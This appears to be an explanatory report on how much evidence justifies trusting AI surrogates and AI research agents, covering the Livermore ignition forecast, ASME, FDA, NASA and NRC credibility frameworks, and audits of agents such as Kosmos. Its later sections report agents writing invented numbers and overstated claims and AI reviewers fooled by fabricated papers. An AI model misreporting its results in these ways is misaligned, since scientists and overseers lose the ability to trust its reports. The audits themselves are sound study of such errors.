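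One of their test problems is to extrapolate how much elastic energy a 297.5-micrometre-long piece of silica aerogel, a porous insulating material, stores under load. The piece is too large for the solver to simulate at the necessary resolution, so they train networks first on many small pieces and then on larger ones, up to about 184 micrometres, much as engineers work up a hierarchy of experiments from components to systems.

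In a simplified version with one input, networks with more evidence gave more accurate and less uncertain predictions. Between 150 and 250 micrometres, the standard deviation grew by 50 percent for one of the more plausible networks and by 72 percent, from a larger starting value, for a much less plausible one. Removing weak connections also generally helped, although in one case it reduced the uncertainty without making the extrapolation much more accurate. The solver runs ended at 184 micrometres, so nobody can tell from this example whether either network's interval at 250 was wide enough.

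The validation test has the same difficulty. The pieces left out were about 179 and 184 micrometres long, at most 5 percent longer than the next size down. The target, at 297.5 micrometres, is 62 percent longer than the longest piece in the data. OPAL-surrogate gives a developer a principled way to reject bad networks, and the leave-out test is better than none, but a network can pass it and still be wrong at lengths well short of the target's.

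### The fusion ignition forecast

In December 2022, Livermore tested a surrogate-based forecast against the first laboratory experiment to achieve ignition. At its National Ignition Facility, 192 lasers heat the inside of a small cylinder, producing X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel until the atoms fuse. The facility defines ignition as fusion that releases more energy than the lasers delivered.

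The laboratory came close in August 2021, when a shot with about 1.9 megajoules of laser energy released 1.35 megajoules. It then repeated the experiment with the same design and found the result extremely sensitive to small differences in the capsules and laser pulses. *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*, by Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues, explains that forecasting is hard under these conditions because there are few experiments, the instruments do not measure everything that matters, and results vary randomly from shot to shot.

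*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team made the repeats useful. They ran about 30,000 simulations of the capsule with the solver HYDRA, varying eight inputs that describe what can go wrong, such as uneven compression or capsule material mixing into the fuel, and trained a neural network on the results. For each past shot, they then used the network to search for the inputs that would reproduce the shot's measurements. This search needs about a million model evaluations, too many to run with HYDRA directly.

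The next step was to combine the inputs inferred for the August 2021 shot and its repeats into one probability distribution, which describes how much conditions vary between shots of the same design. Kustowski and colleagues list four shots in their scheme. That is very few for estimating how eight inputs vary, so the distribution must depend considerably on the solver and expert judgement.

For the December 2022 shot, Livermore raised the laser energy to 2.05 megajoules and made the capsule thicker. The old surrogate did not cover this design, and the team might have only two weeks to make a prediction, too little time to run another 30,000 simulations. They instead ran a few dozen at carefully chosen points and used the results to adapt the existing network, a technique called transfer learning. They then passed the distribution of things that can go wrong in a shot through the adapted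 network to estimate the probability of ignition.

Livermore scientists have since given several figures for that probability. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition* reports that the team showed senior leaders a figure just over 50 percent a few days before the shot. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*, published at the time of the announcement, reports that the laboratory's director described the chance as better than 50 percent. But *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) puts the pre-shot prediction above 70 percent.

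| Account | August 2021 design | December 2022 design |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory | 17.3% | 50.2% |
| Kustowski and colleagues | 7% | 48% |
| Spears and colleagues | not given | above 70% |

Later changes to the model's physics may explain the difference. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* reports that they raised the prediction from 50 to 70 percent, though it gives the newer figure as 74 percent. If so, only the figure near 50 percent was a blind forecast, since the team would have made those changes knowing that the shot had worked. Accounts from around the time of the shot also support the lower figure. The two published probabilities for the August 2021 design differ by more than a factor of two, which suggests that the predicted probability depends quite heavily on modelling choices.

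The team had projected two to three times the 2021 record, and the shot on 5 December released 3.15 megajoules, 2.3 times that record. This result was towards the upper end of the model's 50 percent probability range.

#### What one success can confirm

Kelli Humbird, one of the forecasters, said afterwards that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model". Suppose a rival model had given the shot a 25 percent chance of ignition. Ignition was twice as likely under Livermore's forecast, so someone who had trusted the two models equally should now favour Livermore's by two to one, which is only weak evidence for it. Likewise, the success favours a forecast of 74 percent over one of 50 percent by only about 1.5 to one, so it gives little reason to prefer one of Livermore's own figures over the other.

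Predicting a range for the energy is a stricter test than a yes-or-no forecast of ignition, because a model could get ignition right and the energy badly wrong. But correct 50 percent intervals should contain the measured energy only half the time, and a single shot cannot show whether they do. The laboratory would need nearly 100 independent shots to measure that rate to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. Humbird told Gizmodo that the facility can make a couple of dozen ignition attempts a year, so this would take about four years, and the designs would keep changing during that time.

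Kustowski and colleagues say that later shots with the 2.05-megajoule design validated the predictions. These shots add evidence about how much results vary within one design, but less about how the next design will perform. In the same 2023 presentation, the team gave ignition probabilities of 74, 83 and 93 percent for three then-untried designs. Forecasts like these are a better test of whether the method works for new designs.

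The forecast was a fairly modest extrapolation. The laser energy rose by about 8 percent, and the team ran HYDRA on the new design, so the network did not have to predict the effect of a thicker capsule. More boldly, the team assumed that the new shots would have the same kinds of flaws as the old ones, and to the same degree. The inferred inputs may also have partly compensated for HYDRA's model discrepancy, as the fitted efficiency of the simple machine compensated for its friction, and that correction may not hold for a very different design.

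A wrong forecast would also have led to only one disappointing shot, because designers had already chosen the capsule with conventional simulations and their own expertise. A director who has to vouch for a weapon needs much stronger evidence than one correct prediction made at even odds.

### The Genesis Mission

The same laboratories are now part of the Genesis Mission, a much larger programme that combines the Energy Department's supercomputers, scientific data and AI systems to speed up discovery. Horwath (2026), in *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, reports that Los Alamos and Sandia will lead 13 projects in the $5 billion programme, on subjects including fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals.

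The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a web page updated in May 2026, warns that AI may produce "incorrect, unverifiable, and potentially harmful outputs" and says that users must understand and reduce these risks. The department is also building testbeds and assessing the scientific abilities of AI models. The page's principles are sensible but do not specify how accurate a surrogate must be, what coverage its intervals need, or who should check the evidence. Sandia's process includes more specific questions that the projects can use as a starting point.

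These questions will be harder to answer if people are no longer involved in each decision. Livermore's Brian Spears expects AI tools to compare fusion experiments with simulations as they happen and choose the next experiment within milliseconds. Reviewers cannot score evidence that quickly, so they would have to approve a range of conditions in advance and rely on the software to stop when it leaves that range. A laser that fired ten times a second would produce 100 results in ten seconds. That would be enough to measure coverage, which now takes years, but only for the kinds of shot the software chose.

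## How standards and regulators decide how much evidence is enough

Under Sandia's maturity model, the people who will use a simulation have to agree on how much evidence they need. VVUQ 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard for medical devices, gives them a method for doing so. ASME says the evidence should be stronger the more a decision relies on the model and the worse the consequences of a wrong decision. The US Food and Drug Administration has since applied the idea to AI, and an ASME committee is trying to write a similar framework for machine learning.

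### Model risk

ASME published VVUQ 40 in 2018 under the name V&V 40. An engineer who follows it goes through roughly six steps:

1. State the question, such as whether a new knee implant will survive ten years of walking.
2. Define the context of use, including what other evidence, such as laboratory tests, will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the model's influence (how much of the answer rests on it) with the consequence of a wrong decision.
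4. Set credibility goals. The standard lists 13 factors, including software quality, numerical error and how closely the validation tests resemble the intended use. The engineer decides how thorough the work on each one must be, given the model risk.
5. Collect the evidence, for example by refining the grid and comparing predictions with experiments.
6. Judge whether the evidence is good enough for the context of use. If it isn't, the engineer can collect more, improve the model, or rely on it less.

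Engineers usually assess model risk by rating influence and consequence separately, for example as low, medium or high, and combining the ratings in a grid. People often describe this as influence times consequence, although the ratings usually aren't numbers that can be multiplied. Engineers rate the consequence without considering the model, because a faulty heart valve is equally dangerous whether a simulation or a laboratory test failed to reveal the fault.

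ASME's worked example, VVUQ 40.1, is about the tibial tray, the part of an artificial knee that sits on top of the shin bone. Trays come in many sizes, so engineers use a simulation to find the size most likely to break and then physically test that size for fatigue. The physical test reduces the model's influence but does not eliminate it, because if the simulation is wrong about which size is weakest, engineers will test a stronger one instead.

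#### One surrogate, two uses

Suppose a manufacturer trains a network on 500 solver runs to predict the highest stress in a tray from its dimensions. Designers could use the network to choose among early ideas, and the manufacturer could also use it to approve trays made to fit individual patients.

| | Choosing early designs | Approving a patient's tray |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which 10 of 200 shapes deserve more work? | Is this tray strong enough? |
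| Influence | Medium, because designers also use their own judgement | High, because nobody tests this tray |
| Consequence of an error | Low: some wasted weeks or a missed idea | High: the patient may need another operation |
| Model risk | Low | High |
| Reasonable evidence | Errors on held-out solver runs, and solver checks of the 10 chosen shapes | A verified solver, stress and fatigue measurements on varied trays, known errors near the edge of the training regime, and a rule for rejecting unfamiliar shapes |

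For the second use, suppose the metal can withstand 500 megapascals and the surrogate predicts a stress of 430. Inside the training regime, the solver's stress is at most 5 percent above the surrogate's, and the measured stress is at most 10 percent above the solver's. The real stress could then reach 430 × 1.05 × 1.10, or about 497, which is just under the limit. If a patient needs a wider tray than any in the training data, and the solver's stress there is 7 percent above the surrogate's, the real stress could reach about 506, which is over the limit, although a 7 percent error would hardly matter to a designer with 200 rough ideas.

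The manufacturer could also lower the risk by changing how it uses the surrogate. If engineers ran the solver on every tray before making it, the surrogate would have much less influence, and most of the evidence would need to support the solver. This is often the better option when there are few final decisions.

VVUQ 40 helps teams decide which models need more evidence than others, but it does not specify how many tests a "high" rating requires. Two careful teams could rate the same model differently, or agree on the rating and still disagree about whether 20 fatigue tests are enough.

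### The drug regulator's seven steps

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a similar method, in seven steps, for AI models that provide evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Developers define the question, define the context of use and assess the model risk. They then write a plan for establishing credibility, carry it out, document the results and any departures from it, and decide whether the model is adequate. According to a footnote, the main concepts in the first three steps come from VVUQ 40, although ASME wrote that standard for physics-based models.

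In one of the agency's two hypothetical examples, Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours. A developer now wants an AI model to decide who can go home. The model's influence is high because it alone makes the decision, and the consequence of an error is high because someone could die, so the model risk is also high.

Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system uses images to check each vial's fill level. A wrong volume could lead to a medication error, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch, so the FDA rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

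That second rating depends on the kind of fault. Sampling will catch a machine that underfills every vial, but if it underfills one vial in 1,000 and the manufacturer measures 20 per batch, the sample has only about a 2 percent chance of including a bad one. For rare faults the AI system is almost the only safeguard, so its influence should probably count as high. Similarly, a few spot checks of a surrogate against a solver can detect a general bias but will usually miss a small region of large errors.

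The FDA may request details of a high-risk model's inputs, design, training data and evaluation, but may need very little information about some low-risk models. It also expects high-risk models to meet stricter performance criteria. It leaves the numbers to discussions with each developer and encourages developers to start those discussions early. The guidance does not cover drug discovery, so a company could use an unreliable surrogate to choose which molecules to make without following any of the seven steps. This makes sense because later tests should catch bad molecules.

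The guidance is probably still a draft. The FDA's web page for it was labeled "Not for implementation" in March 2026. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the pace of the agency's AI plans was uncertain because the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left. In November, the FDA (2026) still described advancing a regulatory framework for AI as a key priority. It used the term "super intelligence", which an executive order tells federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". Even a final version would only make recommendations, and developers could use another approach that satisfies the law.

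### Spacecraft and reactors

NASA published a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, in 2008, partly in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia five years earlier. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had hit the wing. According to the accident investigation board, the foam was hundreds of times larger than the debris in Crater's test data. Crater predicted deep damage, but the engineers discounted the result because the program usually overestimated.

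Under the 2008 standard, analysts rate eight factors from 0 to 4. Some, such as verification and validation, resemble those in Sandia's maturity model. Others cover how people have used the model before and how qualified its operators are. A low rating for validation would have made the size of the foam harder to overlook, but somebody would still have had to decide what to do about a worrying prediction from a program used outside its tested range.

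The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff took a stricter approach to models of critical heat flux and related limits on boiling. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, a 2019 draft for public comment, Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues drew on about 40 years of reviewing such models. NASA defines credibility as a quality that elicits belief or trust, and they object that this leaves out how much trust a particular use requires. Their own definition has no degrees of credibility. People either can or cannot trust a model for its intended purpose, because the decision to use it is also yes or no.

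Kaizer and colleagues divide the goal of a credible model into three others, which concern the experimental data, how the developers built the model, and how its error was measured. They keep dividing until they reach goals that an assessor can check directly. Each of these goals is necessary for credibility, and together they are meant to be sufficient. For each one, they rank the possible evidence from weakest to strongest. In their example, a commuter needs little evidence that a bridge will hold, but the driver of an oversized lorry needs much more.

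A model must meet every goal, so a strong result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. A model with a very low average error can still fail because it has too few measurements in part of its application domain, or because it errs on the unsafe side in one small region. Other goals restrict the model to its application domain and require it to be used with the same computer code as in validation. The code supplies the local conditions to the model, as in the rod-bundle tests, so a critical-heat-flux model tested with one code may be unsafe with another.

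The nuclear framework can be this specific because it covers only one type of model. For example, its goals address the grids that hold fuel rods in place, which are irrelevant to a knee implant.

### A standard for machine learning

ASME's subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, has to find goals that work for many more kinds of model. It has not yet published a standard. The portfolio ASME released in March 2026 runs from VVUQ 1 to VVUQ 60.1, and its symposium programme lists another VVUQ 70 meeting in May.

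The subcommittee has recently made a credibility framework its priority. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, its chair, Kaizer, proposes limiting the framework to models that predict physical values. Most existing frameworks rely on experience and expert judgement, so they may miss a kind of error that nobody has seen before. Kaizer proposes starting instead from axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and working out what follows from them. An assessor then checks whether the evidence for each axiom is good enough.

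The framework treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones, in which people know more than the current data show. In the example of the falling bowling ball, a curve fitted to fall times from up to 60 metres might match the measurements as well as the formula √(2h/g) does. An assessor could then ask, for both models, why the pattern should continue to 100 metres. The measurements are the only evidence for extending the curve, whereas everything physicists know about gravity also supports extending the formula. But the assessor still has to check that the formula applies to the object being dropped, because it would not work for a basketball.

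This approach seems promising because it applies the same scrutiny to physics-based models and surrogates. However, an incomplete set of axioms would miss some errors, and assessors would still have to judge the evidence for each axiom.

### Sixteen recommendations and fifteen ticks

Until there is a standard, developers can use the 16 recommendations of Jakeman and colleagues, which fall into four groups.

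| Group | What developers should do |
|---|---|
| Problem definition (4) | State the model's purpose and what they already know; specify the verification, calibration, validation and application domains; choose the quantities of interest; explain the choice of model structure |
| Verification (2) | Test the code on idealised problems; test its accuracy on realistic benchmarks |
| Validation (3) | Calibrate with probabilities instead of single best values; compare predictions with independent data, using criteria that fit the purpose; quantify the uncertainty of predictions |
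| Continuous credibility building (7) | Document the data; document how they processed it; measure how much random choices in training matter; document how they chose settings such as network size; test the software and make results reproducible; compare the model with alternatives; explain how it makes its predictions |

Poor records can hide real errors. For example, a solver may crash for certain inputs. If developers delete the failed runs without recording them, the surrogate has no training data for those conditions, and users won't know about the gap. Jakeman and colleagues cite a review of more than 140 highly cited papers on machine learning in environmental research. Fewer than 20 percent of the papers used a formal method to choose the model's settings, and 38 percent did not compare their model with any other machine-learning model.

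Jakeman and colleagues did not intend the list as a rigid checklist, and they let the people who will rely on the model decide how accurate it must be. Morrow, Crockett and colleagues (2026), with Jakeman as a co-author, nevertheless scored their surrogate against the list in *Enabling Real-Time Training of a Wildfire-to-Smoke Map with Multilinear Operators*. The surrogate takes a map of how long each place has been burning and predicts where the smoke goes. They trained and tested it on 7,339 snapshots from a solver for the Upper Rio Grande Watershed. Producing the snapshots took nearly 14,000 core-hours.

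They gave themselves 15 ticks and marked probabilistic calibration as not applicable. A tick tells the reader that the team addressed a recommendation and where to find the evidence, which is helpful. But some of that evidence is weak:

- For validation, they cite tests on fires left out of training. Those fires are also solver runs, so the tests do not compare the surrogate with real smoke.
- For uncertainty, they cite charts of how accuracy varies across the test cases, which do not give an interval for a new prediction.
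- For comparison with alternatives, they include a Gaussian process that they trained on only 100 examples, to keep training times similar. Their own surrogate had about 3,300.

The surrogate also performed poorly outside its training regime. Morrow and colleagues measured overlap as the area where surrogate and solver both showed smoke, divided by the area where at least one did. The median overlap was 0.61 for a version trained on all drought conditions. Overlap fell to about 0.3 when they trained the surrogate only on medium drought and tested it on low and high drought. They describe the surrogate as "essentially uninformative" under this shift. The likely reason is that drier fuel gives off more smoke, and the surrogate's inputs do not include moisture.

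Morrow and colleagues report this failure openly and plan to train on the full range of conditions they will study. But someone who looked only at the 15 ticks would not learn about the failure. The researchers also expect to have to calibrate the surrogate against observations when they apply it to different weather, so the recommendation they marked as not applicable will soon apply.

### A framework for any AI system

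The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a much broader method for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a draft in August and invited comments until 6 October. An organisation starts with its own objectives and follows four stages to design an assessment made up of several "events", like a decathlon. The AI system's results provide data on the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

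The draft covers language models and AI agents as well as statistical models, so a laboratory could use it to test an agent that runs simulations, a use VVUQ 40 was not written for. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, Marks (2026) expects the draft to be useful for leaders who rely on checklists. Because the draft is flexible, two laboratories could choose different events and get results that can't be compared. A laboratory might also test thoroughly whether an agent follows instructions but never check the surrogate its answers depend on. VVUQ 40 would be a sensible supplement, since it starts from the scientific question and the harm a wrong answer could do.

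### Can anyone validate a model of nature?

All these frameworks assume that enough evidence can justify using a model. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz challenged the language behind that assumption, arguing that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. They worried that officials would take a "validated" model as proof of safety, for example when deciding where to bury nuclear waste.

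"Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences" (Oreskes et al., 1994) defines verification as showing that a model is true, and argues that this is possible only in a closed system such as formal logic, where all the premises are known. Natural systems are open. Geologists cannot measure every crack in a body of rock, for example, so they have to estimate how easily water flows through it, and conditions may later change in ways the model leaves out.

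Oreskes and her co-authors also pointed out that a successful prediction does not prove a model right, because a different model could have made the same prediction, and two errors in one model can cancel, as the wrong efficiency and the missing friction partly did for the simple machine. They accepted that agreement with observations can support a model, but only partially. They thought models were most useful for guiding further study and challenging existing ideas.

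Part of this dispute is about words, since engineers do not use either term to mean that a model is true. But changing the definitions does not answer the objection about open systems. A model of Humboldt Glacier could match every past observation and still fail by 2100 because a process that has not mattered so far becomes important.

The philosopher Wendy Parker, a keynote speaker at ASME's May 2026 symposium, argues in *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009) and later work that scientists should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose. A model can be false in many ways and still be adequate. Its adequacy depends on how well it represents its target, who uses it, how they use it and in what circumstances. This is close to the idea of a context of use.

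Parker's view makes the question answerable in many cases, because scientists can often say what errors a purpose allows and check whether a model's errors are acceptable. It helps less with long-term forecasts because, as Parker acknowledges, it can be hard to say which past observations a model must match to be adequate for predicting a future climate. Evidence about the past then supports the forecast only with further assumptions about which processes will matter, and Oreskes and her co-authors would say that nobody can verify those assumptions.

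The amount of evidence needed depends heavily on how a surrogate will be used. Suppose one group wants to predict Humboldt Glacier's mass loss by 2100 to within 10 percent, and another only wants to know whether high emissions would cause more loss than low ones. The glacier surrogate of He and colleagues differed from its solver by up to about 10 percent in mass change, so that error alone could reach the first group's limit, leaving no room for the solver's own error. The second group could tolerate the surrogate's error if the two scenarios differ by much more. But the surrogate was trained only on low-emission runs, so the second group would first need solver runs with high emissions.

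## Measured error rates in AI-generated science

Under VVUQ 40, people state a question, choose a model and collect evidence about that model. An AI research agent, which is a language model that can run other programs, can now do much of this work. Given a goal and perhaps a dataset, it proposes hypotheses, searches the literature, writes and runs code, and reports its conclusions. The code may analyse measurements, set up a solver or call a surrogate. Even with a perfectly accurate surrogate, the agent can still draw a wrong conclusion if it runs the surrogate for the wrong material or reads too much into the output, so several groups have measured how often agents' conclusions are right.

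### Kosmos, statement by statement

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe a system of the same name built by the company Edison Scientific. A scientist supplies a dataset and an objective. In each cycle, Kosmos assigns up to ten tasks to agents that analyse the data or read papers, stores summaries of the results, and uses them to choose the next tasks. A run lasts up to 12 hours and on average involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final reports cites either a paper or the code behind it.

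To measure accuracy, the company took 102 statements from three reports it considered representative and asked independent scientists to check them. A statement counted as supported if a scientist could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature, and as refuted if their work gave a different result. The scientists did not see the code or papers Kosmos had cited. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and the total of 102.

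| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Finding from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Kosmos was least accurate on interpretations, which are usually what readers most want from a report. Only 19 were evaluated, so the true share of accurate interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 77 percent. Mitchener and colleagues think the errors probably arise because Kosmos treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. The evaluators also noted that its claims tend to be too strong.

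An average report describes three or four discoveries, with about 25 claims for each. At the overall rate, about five of the 25 would be wrong. If errors were independent, only about one discovery in 300 would have no wrong claims. Errors probably cluster, so the real share of error-free discoveries is higher, but most discoveries likely still contain a few mistakes.

Hiding the original code made the check more independent, because the scientists could not repeat a bug in it. But a mistake in the data would affect both their analysis and Kosmos's. For example, Kosmos analysed the same measurements of mouse brains as a then-unpublished study of cooling, and its estimates for the 15 main molecules matched the study's almost exactly. The match is good evidence that Kosmos analysed the data correctly, but not that the instrument was accurate. Kosmos also concluded that the brains were recycling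 certain molecules instead of making new ones, which the data could not establish because they contained only the amounts present at one time and not the rates of production.

The procedure may also have raised the score a little. When a scientist was unsure because a statement was badly worded, the company clarified it or added information and asked for a definite answer. A reader of the original report would not have had that help.

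A statement could pass this kind of check and still mislead, as one of the featured discoveries shows. Kosmos selected a genetic variant associated with type 2 diabetes and predicted that it disrupts the binding sites of 12 proteins that regulate genes. It then searched several databases to see whether the nearby genes are known targets of those proteins. The test for one protein, ATF3, gave a p-value of 0.042, and Kosmos made ATF3 part of the proposed mechanism. Even if none of the 12 proteins had any connection to the genes, 12 independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 46 percent of the time, which is the same selection effect as in a search for materials. A scientist who reran the ATF3 test would get 0.042 again and mark the statement as supported. The team found other data that support a role for one of the nearby genes, but those data don't show that ATF3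 is involved.

### Audits of other systems

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarises several audits of automated research. In a 2025 audit, Beel and colleagues found that 5 of 12 experiments failed to run properly and that 4 of the 7 resulting manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. For SciIntegrity-Bench, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested systems on constructed dilemmas about research integrity. In 34.2 percent of 231 runs, the system failed or produced flawed output. This rate is useful for comparing systems, but it probably overstates how often they go wrong in ordinary work, where such dilemmas are less common.

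Other researchers plant errors, so they know where each one is and can calculate a detection rate. *ScientistCrew* (2026) does this for a group of agents that write a paper and audit it. The researchers rewrote six claims to go beyond the evidence, for example by calling a difference significant when it wasn't. With only six planted errors, an auditor that caught them all could still miss up to 39 percent of such errors, at 95 percent confidence. Planted errors may also be easier to find than those an agent makes itself. Two people therefore also checked five finished papers by hand to see which errors had survived, although they used an AI assistant to refine their notes.

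*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes a check of one AI-generated report against the agent's own files, covering function names, parameter values, citations, reported metrics and figures. The check found no substantive mismatch. This rules out invented numbers of the kind Beel and colleagues found, but a report can match its code and still be wrong if the code calculates the wrong thing.

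Asking agents to reproduce existing papers gives a larger sample, because each paper supplies an answer for every claim. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce 2,190 claims from 20 papers. It reproduced 1,694 (77 percent), came close on 76 and failed on 420. The agent's own opinion of its success did not decide the verdict. A language model extracted each result and judged whether the agent had used a suitable method, and ordinary code then compared the numbers. The effective sample is smaller than 2,190, because the claims came from only 20 papers and one missing file or misread method could affect every claim in a paper.

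When an AI agent fails to reproduce a paper's result, the error may be the agent's or the paper's. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests agents on machine-learning papers, reduces this ambiguity by excluding papers whose data or trained models are unavailable. A successful reproduction doesn't prove the result correct either, because the agent may have repeated the paper's mistake.

These figures should be compared with a human baseline, but the available baselines are not closely comparable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which researchers requested data and code for 204 randomly chosen papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26 percent. In another study, one person tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine-learning papers using only the published descriptions and succeeded for 63.5 percent. Both rates partly reflect missing data, code or detail,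 so they don't show that people make more errors than Kosmos. In a fair comparison, the same evaluators would judge a mixture of human and AI statements about the same data without knowing which were which.

Using a language model as the judge makes large audits affordable, but the judge may make the same errors as the system it checks. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 statements wrong and the judge normally catches 80 percent of errors. If the two models' errors are independent, the judge misses four. If the judge shares half of the agent's errors, it misses all 10 of those and two of the others, for a total of 12. The audit would then report 8 errors instead of 20, and a larger sample would not correct the undercount.

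### Simulations that run but solve the wrong problem

A physics simulation set up by an AI agent can pass the easiest check, which is whether it runs, and still solve the wrong problem. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 220 cases for MOOSE, a program for simulating several physical processes together. The study gave three language models one attempt at each case and compared the equations in the resulting input files with those in an expert's version. Among the files that ran, 41 to 60 percent solved a different problem from the one intended. Among those that ran to completion, the share was only slightly lower, at 39 to 56 percent.

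Suppose someone asks a model how a metal rod warms up over an hour, and the model leaves out the term for change over time. The program may run without an error message and return the final, steady temperature instead. The numbers look reasonable, and grid refinement would show that they accurately solve the equations in the file.

Song and colleagues could make this comparison without running a solver because each component of a MOOSE file adds a known term to the equations. To test their checker, they rewrote the expert files in 962 ways that kept the physics the same, and it accepted all of them. It flagged 1,286 of 1,313 changes that altered the physics and accepted none of the other 27. The high error rate is therefore unlikely to come from experts and models writing the same equations differently. The check relies on the expert's equations being right for the task and covers only what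 the file encodes, so a file that passes could still contain a poor assumption about the real rod.

*Reliability by Architecture* (2026) lists other ways such set-ups go wrong. A model may assign a reasonable value to the wrong region of the object, choose starting conditions that don't fit the material, or simulate a different operating schedule from the one requested. It may also break a working part when it tries to fix an error. Letting an agent retry until the program stops crashing therefore removes only some of these errors.

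Writing a solver from scratch is harder still. *WorldSolver* (2026) has 168 tasks drawn from 61 computer-graphics papers. The best agents tested, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude-Opus-5, scored 48.7 and 46.7 percent overall. Agents had difficulty producing programs that ran, and more difficulty getting the appearance and physics right. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so current agents may do better. But graphics researchers mainly need motion that looks right, and engineers often need more accuracy than that.

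There is less evidence on whether agents notice that a result is wrong. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (2026) points out that a model that writes code in one go never observes what the simulation does, and that ordinary software tests don't check the physics. In *PhysCodeBench* (2026), separate agents for correcting and refining the code nearly tripled the best commercial model's pass rate on physical checks. That suggests the models often left errors that another round of checking could find. However, *PhysCodeBench* uses GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as examples of the problem, and both models are now old.

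Song and colleagues gave models their checker's report to help them repair their files. When the intended equations came from the model's own reading of the request, the report helped less than simply asking the model to check its own work. It could also carry misreadings of the request into the code. As the researchers corrected these misreadings, the report became more useful than the self-check. A model that misreads a request can therefore write the wrong simulation and then approve it based on the same misreading.

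### Finding errors by reading

Reviewers usually work from the finished paper and don't have time to repeat the research. In *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested how well auditors could detect hidden methodological flaws in papers by two AI research systems. Some flaws had arisen naturally, and the researchers had introduced others. Audits of the manuscript alone were right in 53.7 percent of cases, little better than guessing, which would be right about half the time because the dataset was balanced. Accuracy rose to 81.5 percent when auditors also had the files from the research process.

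That is a large improvement, but if most papers were sound, many of the audit's flags would still be false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers have a serious hidden flaw and the audit is right 81.5 percent of the time for both flawed and sound papers. It would flag about 82 flawed papers and 167 sound ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged papers would be sound. Someone would have to examine all 249, and the other 18 flawed papers would pass.

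AI reviewers are also vulnerable to papers designed to impress them. Jiang and colleagues (BadScientist, 2026) submitted fabricated papers to AI reviewers, which accepted 82 percent of them in the worst configuration tested. Li and colleagues (2026) found that changing a paper's rhetoric but not its content can shift an AI reviewer's scores. Training an agent to get good reviews from AI reviewers may therefore partly train it to write persuasively.

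People are not a reliable safeguard either. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, human peer review detects fewer errors than people assume, and expert reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. One noted that all three AI reviewers had spotted circular reasoning that a good human reviewer had missed. Another thought that one model's complaints about reproducibility were valid but probably called for minor fixes that did not affect the science. These individual comments are not error rates, but they suggest that people and models may miss different problems, in which case using both would help.

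The order of human and automated review also matters. In *MLReplicate* (2026), human experts reviewed 10 AI-generated papers that had already passed an automated stage, so they could find errors the automated review had missed but not good papers it had rejected.

### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

Reviewers may find proposals even harder to judge, since there are no results yet. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. In the final test, a model has to pick the proposal the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs, which are based on labels they felt strongly confident about. The paper estimates that an experienced researcher would agree with the labels 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed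 60 percent of the time. The uncertainty on that figure is about 10 percentage points either way, so it is barely distinguishable from the 50 percent expected from guessing.

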